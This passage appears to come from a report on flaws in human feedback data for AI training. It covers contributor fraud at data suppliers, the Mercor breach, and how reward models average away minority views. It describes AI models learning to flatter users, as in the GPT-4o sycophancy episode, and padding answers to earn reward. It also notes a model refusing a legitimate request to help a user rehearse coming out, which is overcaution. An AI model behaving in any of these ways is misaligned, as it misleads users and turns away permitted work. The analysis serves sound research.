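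Suppliers pay different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more through an account registered in Canada or Italy. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market for these accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Some workers try to buy an account, while others work on the owner's account and split the earnings. Sellers said they get past identity checks by borrowing the documents and phone number of someone who lives in the right country. They then route their internet traffic through a household connection there, which is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN.

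AlgorithmWatch's reporters tested the market in three ways.

- **Opening an account.** A reporter posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain, in a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. A man who called himself Felix and had a Kenyan phone number asked for Bartolome's details and began to register an Outlier account in his name. Outlier sent a text message to the Spanish phone and asked for a photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. The test reached the identity check but did not show that a false registration would pass it.
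- **Buying an account.** A seller called Rehan offered Bartolome an Outlier account for $70 and said that it paid $35 an hour. Once he had the money he asked for $30 more, supposedly for extra software, and then for another $50. The reporters paid the first two sums, refused the third and never received an account.
- **Hiring a worker.** As "Tudor", an account owner, the reporters offered 40% of an Outlier account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six people from Kenya. One showed them a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and whose owner gave him half the earnings. Another sent images of work on an Italian account, with dates and project names.

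The purchase proved only that sellers cheat buyers. The images from the third test are better evidence that people work on other people's accounts, but they came from people who wanted a job, and AlgorithmWatch does not report confirming the images with the account owners or Outlier. Only Felix's word supports his claim to set up ten accounts a day. Offers of accounts are clearly common, and some account sharing very probably takes place, but nobody has measured how much of a supplier's work comes from shared accounts.

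Another of the six, Mugo, said that he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If he was telling the truth, Outlier eventually detected the accounts, but until then a developer could have mistaken one team's opinions for those of 40 independent judges.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company did not answer directly. A spokesperson said Outlier requires every contributor to pass identity verification, monitors behaviour for signs of fraud and investigates suspicious accounts. A contributor in Germany told the reporters that Outlier had begun banning many more people.

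When an account is shared, the developer has a false record of who did the work. A developer that wants Italians to judge whether an answer in Italian sounds natural may get the opinion of someone who has never lived in Italy. It also can't go back to the person who made a strange judgement, because it has the wrong name. The work itself isn't necessarily bad. A mathematician in Nairobi may be better at the tasks than the account's owner in Toronto, and the man with the Canadian account said that accounts were suspended for poor work.

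Some of these workers could once get this kind of work legitimately through Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, which operated on a large scale in Kenya until it shut down there in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests this is one reason so many of the people offering to work on others' accounts are Kenyan.

### Spam in the Bulba project

Unqualified people apparently didn't always need someone else's account to do this work. In a Scale AI programme called Bulba Experts, specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 report by the business magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. The documents included complaints about "spam", meaning gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

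A former manager who had reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled another team assigning 800 spammers to the project at once. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid and that some who were caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. The company advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI-written text. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Banning a country shuts out its honest workers but does little to stop people who can fake their location. It probably also raises the price of accounts from countries that are still allowed.

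Scale AI disputes the story. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that it was full of inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards caught spam and removed it "before anything goes to customers". His statement does not rule out that a great deal of spam entered Scale AI's own systems, and it is unclear how much reached customers. Inc. only raised the possibility that unqualified workers had muddied Google's data, in a passage quoted by *AI Management* (2025), a blog post about the affair. Landymore wonders whether the spam might help explain the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence.

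Scale AI also left project files open to anyone with the link. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Business Insider found 85 such documents. They included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, some of which explained what its chatbot Bard was bad at. Spreadsheets listed contributors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one set of names was of people the company had "mistakenly banned".

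Outsiders could edit some of these files as well as read them. That could be worse than a leak, because a changed instruction can affect every label made under it. Contributors would be following the altered instructions honestly, so checking for dishonest contributors would not reveal the problem. Ticong does not report that anyone made such a change. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

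### When contributors use chatbots

Data suppliers sell verified human expertise, so they forbid contributors to use AI. Employees told Dzieza that keeping AI-written work out is a constant battle.

One contributor, a retail expert, had to invent requests for business dashboards that a model would fail to carry out. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request too hard for them. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human.

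The best-known measurements of how often workers use AI to do their tasks date from 2023 and concern ordinary crowdworkers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate.

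These figures are a poor guide to data suppliers in 2026. Chatbots summarise well and people find summarising tedious, which makes cheating attractive. Paid experts also have more to lose if they get caught. But chatbots have become much more capable since 2023, and many more people use them at work. The follow-up still suggests that a ban alone won't stop the practice.

Undisclosed chatbot use is harmful mainly because the developer thinks it is getting something else. For example, a developer may buy an expert's rubric to find out what its model overlooks. If the expert got the rubric from a chatbot, the rubric may well have the same gaps as the model, and the developer will think an expert found nothing missing. The reason usually given for the ban is "model collapse", the gradual decline of models that train on other models' output, but that can't be the whole reason, since developers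 deliberately use a great deal of model-written training data.

### What low pay and deadlines do to honest work

The retail expert broke the rules to finish on time, not to make the model behave in any particular way. A saboteur would want a particular result and might work slowly and carefully to get it. More time and better pay would help with rushed work but do almost nothing about sabotage.

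GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes for a review. Someone with a third of that time could still decide which of two reports looked better, but would have to skip some of the work of opening spreadsheets and checking sums. Among the workers that AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, more than half of those with an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said that they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and they asked for workers' opinions instead of measuring errors. The survey therefore supports the link between haste and poor labels, but can't show how large the effect is.

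Monitoring workers' time can hide how long tasks take. Chris, who used to write for reality television, worked for Mercor, where a program called Insightful tracked his time to the second. His pay could be cut for time the program classed as unproductive. He noticed that people who admitted to exceeding the target time tended to be gone the next day. So he switched Insightful off while he read the instructions, and if he went over the target, he kept working unpaid.

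The supplier's records would then show less time than the task really took, which could seem to justify a shorter target. Chris's records might also look much like the retail expert's, even though he turned the software off to put in more work and she turned it off to use a chatbot.

Contributors also have trouble finding out what they are doing wrong. Workers in several professions told Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. Chris said that workers who asked for guidance might get a picture of a corgi captioned "Use your judgment". When people have to guess what is wanted, they guess differently, and in the dataset those differences look like disagreements about quality.

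A Nigerian contributor to Mindrift spent nearly three months on tests and assessments before she got any work. The company later blocked her account for breaking a rule but never told her which one, and she lost about $140 she had earned. Contributors can't correct a mistake if they don't know what it was, and a supplier that won't discuss its bans is unlikely to find out which ones were wrong.

High turnover adds to this. Ephantus Kanyugi, who trained recruits for other platforms in Kenya, told Arends and Cleary that most people were not paid for their first month's work and that perhaps 10% stayed. The supplier then has to replace those who leave with people who have never done the tasks.

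### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM. The group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which stayed available for roughly 40 minutes. Installing and running either version could expose a computer's passwords and access keys.

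Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about those claims.

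Much of what has circulated since comes from the hackers or from people suing the company:

| Reported loss | Basis |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor confirmed it |
| About four terabytes of data, including source code, a user database, interview videos and identity documents | Lapsus$'s claims and court filings |
| Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | Reported as possible |
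| Developers' labelling instructions and criteria for selecting data | Reported as possible |
| Altered labels, rubrics or instructions | No report |

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not stop its projects. The first class action followed on 1 April, accusing Mercor of inadequate security. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts at least seven such suits and lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. Some of the suits also object to the monitoring that produced the screenshots.

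Tampering with training data could change how an AI agent behaves, but stealing a copy would not by itself, because the original data stays the same. Stolen rubrics would still show a competitor what a developer wants its model to do, and might help someone write answers that score well without being good. Stolen identity documents could help criminals open accounts in real people's names, including at other data suppliers.

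Tampering would mean reversing preference comparisons or rewriting rubrics before a developer trained on them. Because Mercor supplied Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a successful attempt might have reached several companies' models. There is no public evidence that anyone tried, and Lapsus$ claimed only to have taken data. Tampering is still possible, because stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder change files as well as read them. To rule it out, Mercor or its clients would have to compare the data with copies the intruders could not have touched, or with signed records of what each contributor submitted.

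## Whose preferences are counted and how averaging hides disagreement

Training data can misrepresent what users want even when every contributor is honest and careful and nobody has tampered with the data. The developer may recruit people who differ from its users, write instructions that steer contributors' judgements, or combine the answers in a way that discards the views of a large minority.

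### Who gives the feedback

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 opinion-poll questions to nine language models and measured how closely the answers matched those of 60 US demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had only pretraining, scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. Text-davinci-003, which also had training on human feedback, matched both groups less well, with a larger drop for very conservative Americans (to 0.661) than for very liberal ones (to 0.711).

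The feedback-trained models also moved towards the views of educated and wealthy people, and all nine models poorly reflected the views of people over 65, Mormons and widowed people. The comparison does not isolate the annotators' influence, because the companies' instructions and other training data could have had the same effect.

PRISM, a dataset from 2023, links feedback to the people who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

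The researchers then simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US data, panels of 100 white people did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they preferred it only 45% of the time.

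*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such differences carry over into a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages appear to be differences in the odds of a higher rating. If so, the groups' average ratings differed by well under one point on the five-point scale.

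The researchers fine-tuned seven small models on each group's ratings separately. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made the models about 3.5 percentage points less toxic. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White participants' instead of Black participants', made them about 5 points more emotionally aware. The panel's make-up therefore changes behaviour, though not by much here. An AI judge did the scoring, using its own standard of emotional awareness. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

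Preferences also differ by education. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that developers who hire mostly experts might train an agent to be blunter than most users would like.

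### When all the answers are alike

Recruiting a wider range of people achieves little if they have to choose among similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a contributor who wanted the first kind can only choose the best of those four, and the dataset will not record that preference.

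To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. Opinions varied widely within every country. But the English answers from 21 models almost all favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model leaned towards tradition, or towards economic and physical security.

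As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", instead of generating each independently. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers barely learned any of the target values, but those fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge made the choices in this experiment, so it shows that models can learn such preferences through training, not how people would have chosen.

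Meta then used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. By contrast, Anthropic's widely used 2022 HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people. Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt.

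### What the instructions tell people to value

A panel that mirrors the population can still produce skewed labels if the developer tells its members what to prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes InstructGPT's developers acknowledging this: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about awkward cases in a chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such a test removes careful people who see the task differently, as well as careless ones.

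*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators. In "extension", they apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could handle. They can also provide evidence about some question, or have the authority to decide how a model should behave. A developer that gives annotators this authority has to accept answers it dislikes, so screening them for agreement with the developer defeats the purpose.

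Instructions can also conflict within one dataset. Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more helpful and honest answer for half of the HH comparisons, and the less harmful one for the other half. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The model trained on both had no information about which instruction applied to each comparison, so a harmful answer could earn a high score by being helpful.

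Annotators given the same instruction can interpret it differently and so choose different answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. In PRISM, 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, making it the most common request, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that participants disagreed about what truthfulness was. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted every side of the argument, and some wanted unpopular facts that they thought political correctness suppressed.

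### How one score hides two groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a contributor's choice but is not among the reward model's inputs. The contributor's identity is usually hidden in this way. They proved that a standard reward model then ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a contributor prefers it to another output in the set:

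Borda count of a = average over all outputs b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any scores. Real training only approximates these conditions.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether an agent that fills in official forms should submit each form at once, show the user a short summary to confirm, or go through every field with them. Sixty per cent of contributors have simple paperwork and want speed. The other 40% have complicated paperwork, and a mistake can delay them by weeks. The table gives each group's satisfaction out of 10 and the scores a reward model would learn if contributors always chose the option they liked better.

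| How the agent finishes | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average satisfaction | Share of comparisons won | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits at once | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 0.27 |
| Asks the user to confirm a summary | 9 | 8 | 8.6 | 50% | 0 |
| Goes through every field | 8 | 10 | 8.8 | 40% | −0.27 |

The learned ranking matches the majority's exactly and reverses both the minority's ranking and the ranking by average satisfaction. Going through every field would lower the majority's satisfaction by two points and raise the minority's by ten, but comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one ending to another. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the three endings start out equally likely and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the ideal agent submits at once about 93% of the time and goes through every field less than 1% of the time.

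The reward model would learn the same scores if everyone were mildly undecided and each person chose immediate submission 60% of the time. Nobody would then mind the result much. In the example, however, the same 40% of people get the result they don't want every time, and the developer can't see this unless it records who made each choice.

A better method of fitting the data would not solve the problem, because the comparisons show which option each person prefers but not by how much. If the minority's satisfaction scores had been 8, 8.5 and 9, everyone would have made the same choices, but submitting at once would have had the highest average, at 9.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such comparisons.

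The Borda count also depends on which other outputs are in the set. Suppose the developer adds a fourth ending, in which the agent hands back a blank form. The majority ranks it last, and the minority ranks it above only immediate submission. Everyone's preferences among the original three stay the same, but confirming a summary now wins 67% of its comparisons while immediate submission still wins 60%, so the summary comes first. A developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which candidates to show, without altering any labels.

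The Borda count can be a reasonable rule. When people differ only through random noise that affects every output alike, it ranks outputs in the same order as average satisfaction. It also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as "distortion", the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the trained model achieves. An agent that always submits at once has a distortion of 8.8/6, or about 1.5. In the worst cases, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO can have unlimited distortion. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of outputs that no alternative beats on average, has the best worst-case guarantee of any method. An agent trained this way would still submit the form at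 once, because 60% of contributors prefer that to either alternative.

Some developers combine the ratings of each output before training, which can remove disagreement even earlier. Ali and colleagues measured how much several ways of doing this reduced toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, but raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the answers, so that model was trained on far less data. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer, since both produce one label per answer, and it suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information. Filters meant to remove bad labels can discard that information too, because a rare opinion may look like an error.

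### Ways to represent more people

Representative sampling is the most direct remedy for a skewed panel, but it doesn't change how answers are combined. The problem in the form example would remain even if the contributors were a perfect sample of the agent's users. Developers also have to decide whom the sample should represent. Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) survey of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, points out that national averages can conceal differences between subgroups, while very fine subgroups contain too few people for reliable estimates. Checking a model against an average can also be misleading. In the survey's hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly.

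A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group. This becomes difficult when groups overlap, since an elderly Brazilian lawyer belongs to at least three groups but can receive only one answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes all of a user's groups into account. With enough data, it guarantees that no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular within any group than the algorithm's own answers. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

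The guarantee depends on how many contributors each group has, so a group that makes up 1% of the population needs a total sample forty times as large as a group that makes up 40%. The developer must also know which groups each user belongs to, and because agreement within groups is low, group membership is a weak predictor of what a particular person wants.

Personalised models avoid group labels by learning from each user's own choices. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everybody's pooled ratings, and another had also learned from that participant's own ratings. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above a generic one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Most of the improvement came from training on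 ratings from a diverse population, and only about 1.5 points came from tailoring the model to the individual.

The gain might be larger with more data, since half of the PRISM participants had made 19 comparisons or fewer. But both fine-tuned models were also more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and personalisation would not by itself prevent that. Personalisation can also harm other people. For example, many of a shop's customers would probably prefer an agent that issues refunds without checking the order.

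In some cases the agent can ask the user. One question about how carefully to check forms would settle the example for most users. Wu and Bodhwani call this ability to follow a stated preference steerable pluralism, and distinguish it from Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of views that people hold. That works for a question about politics, but an agent has to choose whether to submit a form.

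Another possibility is public deliberation, in which people discuss and agree on principles before any labelling begins. Discussion lets people explain what comparisons leave out. In the form example, the minority could explain that a mistake sets them back weeks, and the majority might well accept a short delay. Anthropic has tried drawing up principles with public input, though Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that only US citizens took part. A larger difficulty is that people can agree on a principle such as truthfulness but mean different things by it, and someone still has to decide what it requires in each case. On some questions people may not agree at all. Among PRISM participants who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not.

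### The case for one common standard

All these remedies treat disagreement as something to respect, but sometimes one side is wrong. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, 9 of which contained errors. In two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. A model personalised to that participant would learn to give false medical information.

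The same can happen with a whole panel. Suppose 90 lay annotators prefer an answer that allows a patient on warfarin to take a little ibuprofen, because it is longer and friendlier, and ten pharmacists prefer one that forbids it. A reward model trained on these preferences would score the dangerous answer higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. Averaging has again overruled a minority, but the pharmacists should prevail because they understand the bleeding risk, not because they are outnumbered. Giving each group its own model would still leave the lay users with the dangerous advice.

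Other disagreements may not reflect real preferences. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that developers should check whether people hold stable opinions before deciding how to combine or personalise those opinions.

A common standard also makes an agent easier to inspect and treats people equally. If a shop double-charges two customers, both should get the same refund, whatever their politics or the style of customer service they prefer.

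The weakness of this approach is that a standard can easily cover more than its writers know about. Pharmacists are experts on bleeding but not on how blunt a warning people want, and a developer's instructions usually cover both. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an earlier proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adjust a model within the community's rules. Users would choose the tone, length and number of confirmations, while a common standard would cover facts and harm to others.

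People still disagree about where those bounds should be. Of the PRISM participants who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. One participant asked a model to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and the model refused. The rule was presumably meant to prevent harm, but here it kept someone from getting help.

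## How honest judges mislead training: flattery, length, fatigue and unstable opinions

If annotators make unrelated mistakes, a large dataset makes up for most of them. Suppose 70% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but one label in five is a random click. A then wins 66% of the comparisons, and the gap in reward that the model learns between the two answers shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.66, but still favours A. Collecting more labels does not correct a mistake that most annotators share.

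### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and annotators choose the longer one 53% of the time. Someone reading the labels would probably not notice this preference. The reward model learns a reward gap of ln(53/47), or about 0.12, and reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of β multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.12/β).

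| β | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Its share, from 50% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.02 | about 400 | 99.8% |

The effect can also build up within an answer. If the reward model has learned to add 0.12 for each extra paragraph, three extra paragraphs add 0.36, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 37. Annotators may never have seen answers that long, and might have disliked them.

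Length is an easy pattern for a reward model to learn because almost every pair of answers differs in length, whatever the topic. Annotators can see length at a glance and have some reason to favour longer answers, which often contain more information. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier case in which a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write long answers of lower quality. An agent could similarly learn to end each task with a long report, which looks like evidence of careful work.

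### When agreeing with the user pays

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Annotators may reward it because a supportive answer seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it more common. For a prompt that contains a false belief, an ideally trained model changes as follows:

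change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. Each M is the average of e^(reward/β) over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers or all answers.

If the model never already agreed with the false belief, p is 0 and there is no agreement to amplify. A model that is unsure of the facts is much more vulnerable. With a small β, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate the average, so sycophancy can increase even if corrections score higher on the whole.

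The bias in the rewards comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Its direction depends on the average log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing answer, not on which type wins more often. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The average is (9 × ln(60/40) + ln(1/99))/10, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours corrections because the near-unanimous rejection of the absurd flattery outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other pairs.

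Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and publicly available reward models scored them. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. Optimising for reward therefore made the answers more truthful on most of the prompts, because the reward model favoured the truth there.

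One proposed remedy for sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. With only two possible answers, the penalty is the reward gap between them. The paper proposing this proves that the right penalty stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but it does not report training a model this way. A developer would need a program that can distinguish agreement from neutrality and identify when the user is wrong. If the program mistook a true belief for a false one, it would penalise the model for agreeing with a user who was right.

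They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer consistent with it. If they are right, users' votes on answers to their own prompts should show more of this bias than paid annotators' labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model much more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its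 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests before release were mostly good, and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

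OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the numbers looked good. It released the update because the users who had tried it were positive, but later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

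The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to let more people test models before release, and to offer a choice of default personalities. The fuller account on 2 May promised changes to the release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
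- Sycophancy tests become part of the review.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The episode fits the theory, but it does not show how much of the change came from the votes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the votes. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The A/B test gave so little protection because it and the new reward both measured whether users liked an answer at the time, so a model that flattered them would do well on both. This can happen even when users vote honestly, though votes can also be used to manipulate training deliberately.

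### Opinions that change when the question comes back

So far the annotators have had a real preference, even if it was for the wrong thing. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers that people give because someone asked, without having an opinion. Constructed preferences fall in between. People form them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so the answers carry some information but may change with the wording. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across wordings. The researchers separate all three from measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task.

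They looked for each type in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a participant had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages are shares of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all ratings.

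The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

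The finding that filtering flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts comes from PluriHarms alone. Li and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators, drawn first from everybody and then only from the more consistent half. The counts in their appendix do not match the 18.6% figure. Out of 150 prompts, the verdict changed for 17 (about 11%) when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Only the two counts together come to 18.7%. The researchers also deliberately chose prompts that divide people, so filtering would probably flip fewer verdicts in an ordinary dataset.

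The more consistent half of raters rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so removing the others makes the verdicts stricter. That would be an improvement only if the people removed had no stable opinion, which can't be established from this measure of inconsistency. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among different prompts on the same theme with how much they vary among random prompts, and doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. A person who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm therefore counts as consistent, while a person who gives 10 to a question about preventing it and 95 to a request for methods counts as inconsistent, even though the second person may have the clearer opinion.

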